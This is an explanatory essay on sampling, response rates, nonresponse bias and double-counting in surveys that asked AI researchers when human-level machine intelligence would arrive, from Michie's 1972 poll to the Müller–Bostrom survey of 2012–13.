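# Sampling, response rates and double-counting in surveys of AI experts about machine intelligence timelines

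## The first polls of AI researchers and the survey terms they illustrate

In a survey of AI timelines, researchers ask people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) when they expect machines to match human ability. Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh, published the earliest known example in 1973. The next came more than thirty years later. Since then, new surveys have appeared every few years, with samples ranging from a few dozen people to a few thousand. People now routinely cite the predicted dates when they debate how soon advanced AI might arrive.

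Most of the recent surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they define it differently. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts and defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues invited people from the author lists of major AI conferences and used a much stricter definition, under which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

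Respondents usually attach a probability to their date. In fixed-probabilities wording, the question gives a probability, such as 50%, and the respondent supplies the year. In fixed-years wording, the question gives a year and the respondent supplies the probability. When Grace and colleagues gave each wording to half of their respondents, the fixed-years half put the milestones systematically later.

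Nobody could check these answers against events at the time, so a survey measures the spread of opinion within some group of people. Michie wrote that forecasters had no objective basis and could only "record samples of subjective opinion". The choice of people is therefore a large part of the method. In 2006, 41% of the voters at an AI anniversary conference said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on general AI put even odds on a machine passing the Turing test (conversing so well that a judge takes it for a human) by 2040. The two polls asked different questions of different groups, and it's hard to tell from the totals alone which difference matters more.

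### Michie's sixty-seven computer scientists

The published account of the 1972 poll is a few sentences and one graph near the end of Michie (1973), *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article in *Nature*. Michie asked how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at the adult human level, and his graph has five points, from 5 years to more than 50. He describes the respondents only as sixty-seven computer scientists from Britain and the United States working in or near machine intelligence.

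A survey's population is the set of people whose views it is meant to describe. For Michie's poll, this would be something like everyone who did machine intelligence research in Britain and the United States. The sampling frame is the list from which people are invited, such as the members of a professional society or the registered participants of a conference. Anyone in the population who is missing from the frame has no chance to answer. Michie describes his population only loosely and doesn't specify a frame.

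For a long time it was unclear whether Michie had run the poll himself, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary page by a research group that studies AI forecasts, leaves the question open. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found the poll's history in the Rockefeller Foundation archives. In June 1972 Michie and nine other men met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. He gave the participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last, and later distributed the same questionnaire to the sixty-seven. Powell also found that Michie had filled the Lake Como guest list largely with friends and fellow members of a close-knit research establishment. He may well have picked the sixty-seven in the same way, but this is a guess, since he never explained how he chose them.

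Michie printed his results as a graph without a table of numbers, and later papers report them differently as a result. Müller and Bostrom give the five points as percentages, while Armstrong and Sotala (2013), in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, read them as numbers of experts.

| Years until adult human level | Müller and Bostrom, labelled as percentages | Armstrong and Sotala, numbers of experts |
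| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 17 | 16 |
| 50 | 19 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 25 | 26 |
| Sum (calculated) | 62 | 63 |

Percentages of a whole group should add up to 100, so the column that adds up to 62 almost certainly contains mislabeled head counts. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, provides a further check. He took his figures from a results table in a 1973 paper by Firschein and colleagues, in which 27% of respondents answered 20 years or less, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50. Armstrong and Sotala's counts, divided by 63, come to 27%, 32% and 41%. These percentages are close enough to make 63 the likely total number of answers, and Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, also counts 63 respondents.

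The median of the 63 answers is the 32nd, which falls on the 50-year option and corresponds to 2022. Grace cautions that the scale is coarse, so some people who chose 50 years may have had 35 in mind and rounded up. Muehlhauser reads the same option as a range from 20 to 50 years, so the median could be anywhere from 1992 to 2022.

The response rate is the number of respondents divided by the number of people invited, and Michie doesn't say how many people he invited. Powell's account, in which Michie distributed the questionnaire to sixty-seven people, would support a rate of 63 out of 67, or 94%. But Michie himself writes only of a poll "among" sixty-seven scientists. He could equally have approached more people and received sixty-seven forms back, four of them with this question left blank. He also reports that about half "of those replying" thought the risk that intelligent machines would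 ultimately take over human affairs was negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial, but he doesn't say how many replied.

Michie's poll corrects the impression left by the bold early forecasts that people remember, which came from experts who chose to publish their views. Muehlhauser collects several of these, including a 1962 guess by the mathematician I. J. Good that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress around 1978, and a 1967 claim by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Of the 63 people who answered Michie, who had not volunteered a forecast in print, only 17 expected human-level machines within 20 years. Armstrong and Sotala suspect that experts who publish predictions differ from experts who are polled, and they offer Michie's figures as a single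 datapoint in favor of the idea. Grace observes that the poll's median of fifty years was longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys.

She drew part of her comparison from a dataset of published predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held, and she noticed that Michie's poll seemed to be in it twice, once under his name and once under the names of Firschein and Coles, who had mentioned the poll in a paper of their own. Double-counting means including one person's answer more than once in a combined total. Here it happened to a whole survey, so adding up the respondents behind the two entries would have counted 63 people as 126.

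### The votes at Dartmouth in 2006

Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question between Michie's poll and 2005. In 2006, Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the summer meeting there that launched the field. The audience used wireless devices to answer 12 multiple-choice questions on the first day, 17 on the second and 10 on the third. The organizers didn't publish the results, but Müller, who had attended, later obtained them from organizers James Moor and Carey Heckman. Müller and Bostrom print three of the first day's questions.

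The sampling frame for this poll was everyone in the room with a voting device. According to Müller and Bostrom, that meant many prominent AI researchers (including every living participant of the 1956 meeting), a set of graduate students funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, and a few theoreticians. It is much harder to say what population this group represents, because a fair list of AI researchers would not start with places reserved for the field's founders and one agency's students.

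The broadest of the three questions was when machines could first simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, a phrase that echoes the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth meeting. Of the 123 votes, six were for "within 10 years", three for 11 to 25 years, fourteen for 26 to 50 years, fifty for more than 50 years and fifty for never. The median vote therefore lies beyond 2056. An average can't be calculated, because "never" isn't a number of years. This is one practical reason to prefer medians in this field, since a median only requires putting the answers in order, and "never" can go last.

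Fewer people voted on the other two questions. The organizers asked how soon anyone would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to simulate thought on a machine, and 89 people answered. The matching question about the brain's architecture then received 110 answers. Because the count fell and then rose, people leaving the room can't fully explain the lower numbers. Some of those present probably skipped a question they found badly posed or outside their competence.

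So a single conference session has several response rates, depending on what counts as a response. With 123 as the denominator, the rates calculated from the printed totals are 72% and 89% for the two brain questions. There may have been more than 123 people in the room, since some may have ignored the first question too.

For the question with 89 votes, the gap is large enough that it could have changed the median. Five voters thought that researchers already understood enough. Eleven chose the next 10 years, nine the next 25, nineteen the next 50, twenty-six "the next 100 years or more", and nineteen never. The first 44 votes therefore fall within 50 years, and the median vote, the 45th, falls in the "100 years or more" group. Two more votes for 50 years or sooner would have moved the median to within 50 years. At least 34 people who had voted on the broader question did not vote on this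 one.

### Two polls with people in common

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How Long Until Human-Level AI?*, polled the audience of AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term AGI is used by a minority of AI researchers who pursue general AI directly as a technical goal, while most of the field works on specific problems. Respondents filled in a paper form and were not anonymous. Müller and Bostrom report that respondents gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040, and do Nobel Prize-level research by 2045.

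Twenty-one people answered. Müller and Bostrom list the response rate as unknown, so a reader can't tell whether the 21 were nearly everyone in the audience or a small, keen minority. The sample is also small. Even if the 21 had been drawn at random from a large population, a standard calculation gives a probability of about 97% that the population's median would lie between their 6th and 16th answers in date order, and the middle half of a set of AI forecasts can easily span decades. The sample wasn't random, because it consisted of people who had travelled to a meeting about building general AI and then agreed to fill in a form about it. More responses from the same meeting wouldn't have removed that selection bias.

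For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled the audience at the 2011 Winter Intelligence Conference, again on paper but this time anonymously. They did report a response rate, 41%, and their 35 responses imply an audience of about 85. They used fixed-probabilities wording and told respondents to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress. The median year for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050.

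The two polls, taken two years apart, give roughly similar dates, but the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first. Müller and Bostrom report that the 2011 group had "significant overlap" with AGI-09, though they give no count. Overlap is the set of people who appear on more than one of the lists used in a survey or a comparison of surveys. The 21 responses from 2009 and the 35 from 2011 could have come from as few as 35 people, if everyone who answered the first poll also answered the second, or as many as 56, if no one did. Matching the forms would not settle the number, because the 2011 respondents did not give their names.

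The two polls aren't independent because their audiences overlapped. If some of the same people answered both, similar dates may only mean that they hadn't changed their minds. Differences are also hard to interpret. Müller and Bostrom describe the 2011 group as slightly more cautious despite the overlap, with a date of 2050 compared with 2030 to 2045 in the other poll. The newcomers may have been more cautious, the repeat respondents may have become more cautious, or people may have thought "human-level machine intelligence" would be harder to achieve than passing the Turing test. With samples this small, a handful of answers could produce the whole difference.

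Suppose one list of experts has 100 names, another has 60, and 20 people are on both. The lists have 160 entries but only 140 people. Suppose also that half of the people on only one list respond (40 of 80 and 20 of 40), along with 16 of the 20 people on both. Counted by person, the response rate is 76 of 140, or 54%. Counted by list, it is 56 of 100 plus 36 of 60, which makes 92 of 160, or 57.5%. The second rate is about three points higher because it counts the people on both lists twice, and they responded at a higher rate than the others.

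The same 16 people are also counted twice in the pooled median (the middle answer when all groups' responses are combined), so they account for 32 of its 92 answers. This barely changes the median if people on both lists expect AI at about the same time as everyone else, but it shifts the median toward the enthusiasts' date if they are enthusiasts. Müller and Bostrom faced this problem in 2012 and 2013, when some of the people they wanted to survey belonged to more than one of their four groups.

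### How far missing answers can move a result

A response rate of 41% sounds poor, but a low rate doesn't by itself make a result wrong. The danger is nonresponse bias, the error that arises when the people who answer differ in their views from the people who don't. For averages, an exact identity connects the two. Let *r* be the response rate. The average over everyone invited is *r* times the respondents' average plus (1 − *r*) times the nonrespondents' average. Subtract that from the respondents' average and what remains is:

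respondents' average − population's average = (1 − *r*) × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average)

"Population" here means everyone on the frame, so the formula does not cover people left off it. Within the frame, the error is the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the average difference between respondents and nonrespondents. If the two groups agree on average, the error is zero even at a response rate of 5%. Sandberg and Bostrom's response rate was 41%. If, purely for illustration, their nonrespondents would have given dates 20 years later on average, the respondents' average would be 0.59 × 20, or about 12 years, too early. At a response rate of 90%, the same difference would make it 2 years too early.

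The identity also applies to averaged probabilities, which fixed-years wording produces. Because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, the average over everyone invited can be bounded whatever the nonrespondents think. If 41% of the people invited respond, and on average they give a 50% chance by some year, the average over everyone invited must lie between 20.5% and 79.5%, which is a wide range. Average dates can't be bounded this way, because a single nonrespondent could give any date, however late.

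The identity doesn't hold for medians. Suppose three of five people respond, with 2030, 2040 and 2100, and the two who don't would have said 2050 and 2060. The respondents' median is 2040 and the nonrespondents' is 2055, so with *r* at 0.6 the formula would put the error at 0.4 × 15, or 6 years. The median of all five is 2050, so the real error is 10 years. The respondents' average is less than a year later than the average of all five, so the same missing answers make the median too early and the average slightly too late. When survey authors average everyone's probability curves and then read off the year at which the averaged curve reaches 50%, the identity holds for the height of the curve in any given year, but not for the year they read off.

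Without further information about the nonrespondents, a survey with response rate *r* gives only a worst-case bound on the median date for everyone on the frame. If all the nonrespondents expect later dates than every respondent, the true median is the 0.5/*r* quantile of the respondents' answers. If they all expect earlier dates, they fill the first 1 − *r* of the ranking, so the midpoint is *r* − 0.5 further along, at the (*r* − 0.5)/*r* quantile of the respondents' answers. The true median must lie between these two quantiles. With a response rate of 80%, it lies between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the respondents' answers. With 60%, it lies between roughly the 17th and 83rd.

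Michie's poll does fairly well on this test if we assume, generously, that his 67 people were everyone he approached. The middle person of 67 is the 34th. If the four people who gave no answer all expected human-level machines very soon, the 34th person overall is the 30th respondent. If all four expected them very late, it is the 34th respondent. Respondents 18 to 37 all chose the 50-year option, so the median is 50 years in both cases. The bound doesn't address the poll's weak point, which is that its sampling frame is unknown.

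The published AI@50 votes don't settle whether the room's median answer on the brain's basic operations was more or less than 50 years. If the 123 people who voted on the broadest question were the whole room, and the 89 who voted on this one were among them, then 34 votes are missing and the median is the 62nd answer, counting from the earliest. If all the missing votes belong at the early end, the median is the 28th of the 89 votes cast, which falls within the next 50 years. If they all belong at the late end, it is the 62nd vote cast, which falls in the category for 100 years or more.

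When the response rate is one half or lower, the responses no longer bound the audience's median, because nonrespondents make up at least half of the audience. Sandberg and Bostrom had 35 answers from an audience of about 85, so the median would be about the 43rd date if everyone's dates were put in order. If the 50 or so nonrespondents all expected human-level machines later than every respondent did, the audience's median would be later than all 35 dates given. If they all expected them sooner, the median would be earlier than all 35, limited only by the date of the conference. Both extremes are very unlikely, but estimating how unlikely requires evidence about the nonrespondents, and Müller and Bostrom report none for any of the early polls.

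## The Müller–Bostrom survey of 2012–13: four groups and their response rates

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that the earlier polls had asked small samples of particular groups and that some had methodological problems. In 2012 and 2013 they sent their own questionnaire to four lists of experts, with about 550 entries in total. They describe how they built each list, when they wrote to it and how many people answered, so readers can examine their sample in far more detail than Michie's.

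Müller and Bostrom kept the questionnaire short, with four questions about AI and three about the respondent, because they hoped this would bring in more answers. The question about the date of HLMI used fixed-probabilities wording. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. For probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, they then picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

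### The four lists

The PT-AI group consists of the 88 participants of "Philosophy and Theory of AI", a conference that Müller organized in Thessaloniki in October 2011. He and Bostrom sent them the questionnaire in November 2012, over a year later. They describe the participants as mostly theorists who do no technical work and often distrust large claims about easy progress. About 15 had come for a workshop on the web and philosophy, so it's debatable whether everyone on the list was an AI expert.

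The AGI group consists of the 111 people who attended two linked conferences, AGI-12 and AGI Impacts, in Oxford in December 2012. AGI-12 belonged to the same series as the 2009 meeting where Baum and his coauthors had polled attendees. AGI Impacts dealt with the risks of general AI, and only seven people attended it alone. Müller and Bostrom organized AGI Impacts and hosted AGI-12. They announced the poll at the meeting and carried it out about ten days later. The vast majority of the group did technical work, but they shared the view that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence.

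EETN, the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, has about 250 members and admits only published AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom approached it in April 2013. They couldn't get the members' individual addresses, so they posted their survey request to the association's mailing list.

For the TOP100 group, Müller and Bostrom took the 100 top authors in AI, ranked by citations over all years, from the scholarly search engine Microsoft Academic Search in May 2013. They removed those who had died, added enough names to get back to 100, and looked up professional email addresses on the web. Counting citations over all years favors people with long careers. The paper describes the group as senior and older than the average academic, with many members in the United States.

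TOP100 has the clearest definition of the four groups, since anyone with access to the same ranking could have rebuilt most of the list. But none of the lists is a random sample of AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom invited everyone on each list, so even a 100% response rate would have shown only what these four groups thought. Two of the groups were made up of people who had chosen to attend a conference organized by Müller, Bostrom or both. Computer science was the home discipline in 107 of the 170 responses, followed by philosophy with 20 and psychology or cognitive science with 14.

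### Invitations and response rates

Outside EETN, Müller and Bostrom emailed each person a personal link to a web form. Those who didn't respond got a reminder after ten days and a final one ten days later. The form accepted answers only through these links, so uninvited people were very unlikely to take part. The links also let Müller and Bostrom see who had answered, so they could send reminders only to those who hadn't. They could also send a single invitation to anyone on several lists, whose answer they then counted once for each list. None of this was possible with EETN, because the request and the reminders went to the whole mailing list.

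The letter to the TOP100 authors invited skeptics to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". In the questionnaire, Müller and Bostrom had defined their milestone without the words "human-level", which they thought generated resistance. They had also avoided established labels such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence", which might have linked the survey to a particular camp. The letter probably undid some of this care. It said that the results would go into Bostrom's next book and gave the title, which began with "Superintelligence" (his term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain), so anyone who found that subject silly had a reason to ignore the email.

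| Group | Invited | Responses | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 | 10% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| Total | 549 | 170 | 31% |
| Total without EETN (calculated) | 299 | 144 | 48% |

The Greek association (EETN) lowers the overall response rate from 48% to 31%, because it accounts for 46% of the invitations but only 15% of the responses. Its rate is also the least certain in the table, because the figure of 250 invitations is approximate and a message to a mailing list reaches only the members who read the list. If 150 of them saw it, for example, 26 responses would be a rate of 17%. Whether 31% or 48% is the fairer summary depends mostly on whether a mailing-list post counts as an invitation.

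PT-AI's response rate also depends on the denominator. Müller and Bostrom note that some of its nonrespondents came from the workshop on the web and philosophy. If none of the roughly 15 workshop participants answered, the rate among the other 73 people was 59%. This is an upper limit, since the paper doesn't say how many workshop participants answered, and any who did would lower the rate among the others.

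Müller and Bostrom attribute the differences in response rate to whether the people surveyed knew them. People on the PT-AI and AGI lists had attended conferences that the two organized and knew who was writing to them, while most people on the other two lists had presumably never heard of Müller or Bostrom. This explanation fits the combined response rates, which were 58% (115 of 199) for PT-AI and AGI and 16% (55 of 350) for EETN and TOP100.

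Acquaintance with Müller probably mattered, but its effect is hard to separate from other differences between the groups. The AGI participants had heard about the poll in person less than two weeks earlier, and the questionnaire was about their own field. The PT-AI participants also knew Müller, but they heard from him a year after the event, and their response rate was 16 points lower. The comparison between EETN and TOP100 fits this explanation even less well. Müller had a post at a college in Thessaloniki, so the Greek researchers were, if anything, more likely to know him than the most-cited authors in TOP100 were. They still responded at about a third of the TOP100 rate, perhaps because they got a group message and the TOP100 authors got personal ones.

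If people had responded only because they knew the organizers, the uneven response rates within a list might not have biased the results much, since there's no obvious reason why Müller's friends would expect AI sooner than strangers would. Responses driven by interest in the topic are more worrying, because people who find the question worth answering may well be those who think HLMI is possible and fairly near. We can't tell from the response rates alone which motive was stronger.

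### What each group expected

| Chance of HLMI | PT-AI | AGI | EETN | TOP100 | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2024 | 2022 |
| 50% | 2048 | 2040 | 2050 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 90% | 2080 | 2065 | 2093 | 2070 | 2075 |

These are medians of the years that respondents gave. For a 50% chance, the AGI group's date is eight years earlier than PT-AI's and ten years earlier than that of the other two groups, as one would expect from people who had chosen to work on general AI. But the gap is small compared with the disagreement within each group. The standard deviation of the 50% dates ranges from 110 years (TOP100) to 200 (EETN). The Greek researchers have the earliest median for a 10% chance and the latest for a 90% chance, so they seem to have been less certain rather than simply more or less optimistic.

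The groups fall in a different order when ranked by mean instead of median. The mean date for a 50% chance is 2072 for TOP100 and 2073 for AGI, a difference of one year, while their medians are ten years apart. The form accepted any year up to 5000, so a few respondents who named years centuries away can move a mean a long way, which is a good reason to rely on the medians here.

The "never" answers also raise a problem for the medians. Respondents chose "never" twice for the 10% chance, seven times for the 50% chance and 28 times for the 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom say that these answers "did not enter in to the averages above", and the tables above that remark contain both means and medians. If the medians also exclude "never", they are too early as a summary of everyone who answered. Including the 28 missing answers would move the median for a 90% chance about 14 places later in the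 list of 170 responses, which could change the printed date of 2075. The median for a 50% chance would move only three or four places, and the date for a 10% chance would hardly change.

The groups differed only moderately on dates for HLMI, but much more on some other questions, including what would happen afterwards. The median probability that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years of HLMI was 90% in the AGI group and 50% in TOP100. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 24% in the AGI group and 6% in EETN. In the AGI group, 46% thought that whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) was among the approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, while nobody in TOP100 did.

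AGI is also the only group with a response rate above one half, so it is the only one for which the worst-case bound from the previous section limits the median of the whole list. The middle person of the 111 would be the 17th of the 72 respondents in date order if all 39 nonrespondents came earlier, and the 56th if they all came later. The median for the full list therefore lies between roughly the 23rd and 77th percentiles of the answers. The paper doesn't report those percentiles, so the limits can't be converted to exact years, but they are unlikely to be symmetrical around the respondents' median of 2040. The form's earliest option was 2012, so the lower limit is at most 28 years before that median, while the group's mean of 2073 indicates a long tail of late dates.

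PT-AI narrowly misses the threshold, with 43 respondents and 45 nonrespondents. If the workshop participants are excluded, and none of them answered, the median for the rest of the group would lie between about the 15th and 85th percentiles of the 43 answers. For EETN and TOP100, the answers alone don't limit where the median for the full list could lie.

### Pressing the nonrespondents

Müller and Bostrom recognized that people who considered HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, might be less inclined to respond. One example was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote the 1972 critique *What Computers Can't Do* and had given a keynote talk at the PT-AI conference. He replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided, and let them print his refusal. He would probably have given a very late date or ticked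 "never", in which case his refusal made PT-AI's median slightly earlier.

To find out what nonrespondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, about a quarter of the nonrespondents in each group. They urged them by personal email to respond, explaining that an answer would help them understand bias. Three replied, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100. Müller and Bostrom left out AGI because it already seemed biased toward early dates, and EETN because it resembled TOP100 and they couldn't tell which of its members had answered. Those two groups accounted for 263 of the survey's 379 nonrespondents.

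The paper reports how far the new answers were from each group's mean and median, so the dates can be calculated. The two TOP100 authors gave average dates of 2015 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2025 for a 50% chance and 2030 for a 90% chance, far earlier than their group. The PT-AI participant gave 2031 for a 10% chance. For a 50% chance, the printed differences give 2083 when measured from the group's mean but 2103 when measured from its median, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. Either way, this person's date for a 50% chance was at least 35 years later than the PT-AI median.

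Müller and Bostrom concluded that the sample was too small for a confident judgment but that they had found no support for the worry that nonrespondents expected later dates. The sample was clearly too small, but the second conclusion is too favorable to the survey. They describe the PT-AI reply as earlier than the group's mean but later than its median, which makes it sound neutral. But the dates usually quoted from this survey are medians, and compared with those, the PT-AI reply supports the worry, while the two TOP100 replies count against it.

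The check was in effect a small survey of nonrespondents with a response rate of 11%, and the 25 people who still didn't answer matter more than the three who did. Of the 17 TOP100 authors, two expected HLMI earlier than their group's median of 2050 and 15 didn't answer, so the share who expected a later date could be anywhere from zero to 88% (15 of 17). Of the 11 people from PT-AI, one expected a date later than the group's median and ten didn't answer, so that share could be anywhere from one in 11 to all of them.

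The three who replied also weren't a random sample of the 28, although the 28 were drawn at random from the nonrespondents. Someone who answers after a personal plea was probably busy or forgetful the first time, whereas someone with an objection like Dreyfus's has no more reason to fill in the form at the fourth request than at the first. The check was therefore least likely to get answers from the people it was meant to find. The other 25 weren't necessarily skeptics, and most of them may simply have disliked questionnaires, but we can't tell from the survey.

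Some skeptics did respond to the survey. About 18% of respondents ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim" when asked which research approaches would help to produce HLMI. Only seven people ticked "never" when asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI, so some of that 18% must have named a year. Several doubters also left comments on the form, which the PT-AI conference series published as *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. J. Mark Bishop wrote that his view of intelligence forced him to answer "never" to the question about dates. He also suspected that the sample would be biased toward optimism unless it came from a broad range of engineers and technologists who actually work in AI. Tom Ziemke complained that most of the questions only made sense to people who believed HLMI was possible, and found it odd that two questions told nonbelievers to assume it would exist. Bishop and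 Ziemke answered anyway, but colleagues with the same complaint may have closed the page, and the follow-up didn't measure how many did.

### Wrong figures in later tables

Other people soon reproduced the survey's dates in their own tables, sometimes with errors. AI Impacts' summary page, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, gives PT-AI's response rate as 43%. The correct rate is 49%. There were 43 responses, so someone probably put the count in the percentage column. The page also gives TOP100's median dates as 2022, 2040 and 2075, but the paper and the results page on PT-AI's website both give 2024, 2050 and 2070. The wrong dates match those for the combined sample, which are in the next row of the AI Impacts table.

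The mistake about TOP100 appears in more sources than the one about PT-AI. A longer list, AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, has the right response rate for PT-AI but the same wrong dates for TOP100, as does the version on the AI Impacts wiki. The wrong dates also appear in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a post for an online group reading Bostrom's book. The post describes the survey as probably the best available at the time and calls for another with more respondents and a higher response rate.

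AI Impacts names Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as the source of its table, so the error could have come from the book. Bostrom reports the medians for all four groups and cautions that the samples are small and may not represent experts in general. The table in the 2016 paperback matches the paper in every cell, including 2024, 2050 and 2070 for TOP100. The error could still have been in the first printing, which would explain why the reading group's post shares it. Otherwise, it was probably copied from one of the two online tables to the other.

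The book expands HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence", and AI Impacts repeats this. Müller and Bostrom had deliberately avoided that phrase in the questionnaire because they expected it to put some experts off. The definition is the same, so the dates still refer to the same milestone, but anyone who relies on these later accounts will think the questionnaire used the phrase.

The small copying error in the TOP100 figures affects the comparison most useful for studying selection. In the wrong tables, the median date for a 50% chance is 2040 both for the most-cited authors in AI and for people who attended a conference on general AI. A reader would reasonably conclude that enthusiasm for general AI had no effect on the dates. In the correct figures, the most-cited authors' median is ten years later.

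## How Müller and Bostrom counted people who belonged to several groups

Some people were on more than one of the four lists. Müller and Bostrom thought these people were unlikely to fill in the same questionnaire twice, so they sent each of them one invitation and "counted a response for each set". One form from someone on both the PT-AI and AGI conference lists therefore counted as a response in each group.

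This is the right rule for the figures on a single group. PT-AI's median should describe everyone at that conference who answered, including anyone who later went to Oxford. If Müller and Bostrom had assigned those people to AGI alone, PT-AI's figures would have covered only the participants who did not attend the meetings on general AI, who may well have expected HLMI to arrive later. The rule makes comparisons between groups a little less informative, because people who appear in both groups bring the two medians closer together.

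Counting one person's form in two groups can cause double-counting in the combined figures, because the form becomes two of the survey's 170 responses. Müller and Bostrom don't say whether they removed the repeats before calculating the combined response rate and medians. They say only that "several individuals" were on more than one list, without giving a number.

### Evidence of repeats in the totals

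The printed total of 549 invitations is the sum of the four lists. Some people were almost certainly on more than one list, so the number of people invited must be somewhat lower.

It is harder to tell whether anyone was counted twice in the responses. The group counts add up to 170, and so does the table of respondents' academic disciplines. The percentages for "never" also fit a base of 170, and PT-AI's results page gives "Total submissions = 170". If Müller and Bostrom had removed any repeated answers from these tables, the totals would be smaller than the sum of the groups. So either nobody who was on more than one list answered, or the combined figures count those people more than once.

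Taken literally, the word "submissions" favors the first possibility, because a person with one link could submit only one form. But it could also mean the number of rows in a file after someone had copied the shared answers into each group. At least one person on several lists probably answered. If five people were on both conference lists, and each had a 49% chance of answering (PT-AI's response rate, the lower of the two), the chance that none answered is about 3.5%. With three people, it is 13%. Some double-counting in the total is therefore likely, though not certain.

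Conference records show that the two audiences overlapped. PT-AI's *Program* (2011) lists Joscha Bach, Tarek Besold and Anders Sandberg as speakers in Thessaloniki. dblp's bibliography page for the Oxford proceedings, *5. AGI 2012*, lists Bach as an editor and the sole author of one paper, and Besold as a coauthor of another, though coauthors don't always attend. Sandberg was very probably in Oxford too, since he was recruiting helpers for the meetings two weeks before they began, in *Volunteers for AGI12?* (2012). He had also helped to word the questionnaire, however, and Müller and Bostrom may have left him out for that reason. We don't know whether any of the three answered. Speaker lists also omit everyone who attended without presenting.

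The best evidence would be the raw data, which Müller and Bostrom promised to post on the project site. A copied response would match its original in every column, including three dates, two probabilities for the step to superintelligence, five for its effect on humanity, and the respondent's discipline and self-rated expertise. Two different people would almost never agree on all of these, so the number of matching rows would be close to the number of repeats. Respondents' comments are weaker evidence. PT-AI's page has 70 comments and none appears twice, but fewer than half of the respondents commented, and an editor would probably have deleted a duplicate.

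Even the raw data wouldn't settle the overlap with EETN, whose members had no personal links. Since PT-AI met in Thessaloniki, some of its participants may well have been EETN members. Such a person would have received a personal link in November 2012 and the mailing-list message the following April, and three things could have happened:

- The person answered only in November. The response counted for PT-AI, but the link gave no sign that it belonged to EETN as well.
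- The person answered only in April. The response counted for EETN, and PT-AI gained a nonrespondent who had in fact responded.
- The person answered both times. The total then contains two real forms from one person, perhaps with different dates, and they wouldn't show up as matching rows.

### What repeated answers do to the rate and the median

Double-counting hardly affects the response rate. Suppose ten people were on two lists each and all ten answered. Counting each person once would give 160 responses from 539 people, or 29.7%, instead of the reported 31%. If none of the ten had answered, the rate would be 170 of 539, or 31.5%. A small drop seems more likely than a small rise, because people who went to two conferences with the same organizer were probably more willing to respond than others.

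There is also a limit on how far repeats can shift the median. Put *n* answers in date order, and the median is at place (*n* + 1)/2. Now remove *d* answers, all from the early end. The median of the rest is at place (*n* − *d* + 1)/2 among the answers that remain. Because *d* earlier answers have gone, this was originally place

(*n* − *d* + 1)/2 + *d* = (*n* + 1)/2 + *d*/2

So the median moves *d*/2 places later. If all the removed answers come from the late end, it moves *d*/2 places earlier, and if they come from both ends, it moves less.

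For example, suppose two people are on both of two lists and give 2030 and 2035 as the year by which they see a 50% chance of HLMI. Three others, on one list each, give 2045, 2060 and 2080. Counting by list gives seven answers with a median of 2035. Counting by person removes the two early repeats, leaving five answers with a median of 2045, ten years later.

With 170 responses and ten repeats, the median could move at most five places, to somewhere between the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the original answers. It would move that far only if all ten repeated answers were on the same side of the median. If seven were earlier than the median and three later, it would move two places.

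We can't tell from the group medians how many years the combined median would shift if it moved five places. People tend to choose round numbers, and the medians of 2040 and 2050 suggest that many respondents picked exactly those years. Moving five places would change nothing if the combined median lies well inside a cluster of answers at 2040, but could take it to the next popular year if it lies at the edge of the cluster. I would guess that the change is small or zero, since "several individuals" doesn't sound like many more than ten.

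### Counting each person once, or in fractions

Müller and Bostrom could have counted each person once in the total and still used their rule for the groups. They could also have split each answer between the lists the person was on, so that someone on two lists contributed half an answer through each. Or they could have published results for the four groups without a total.

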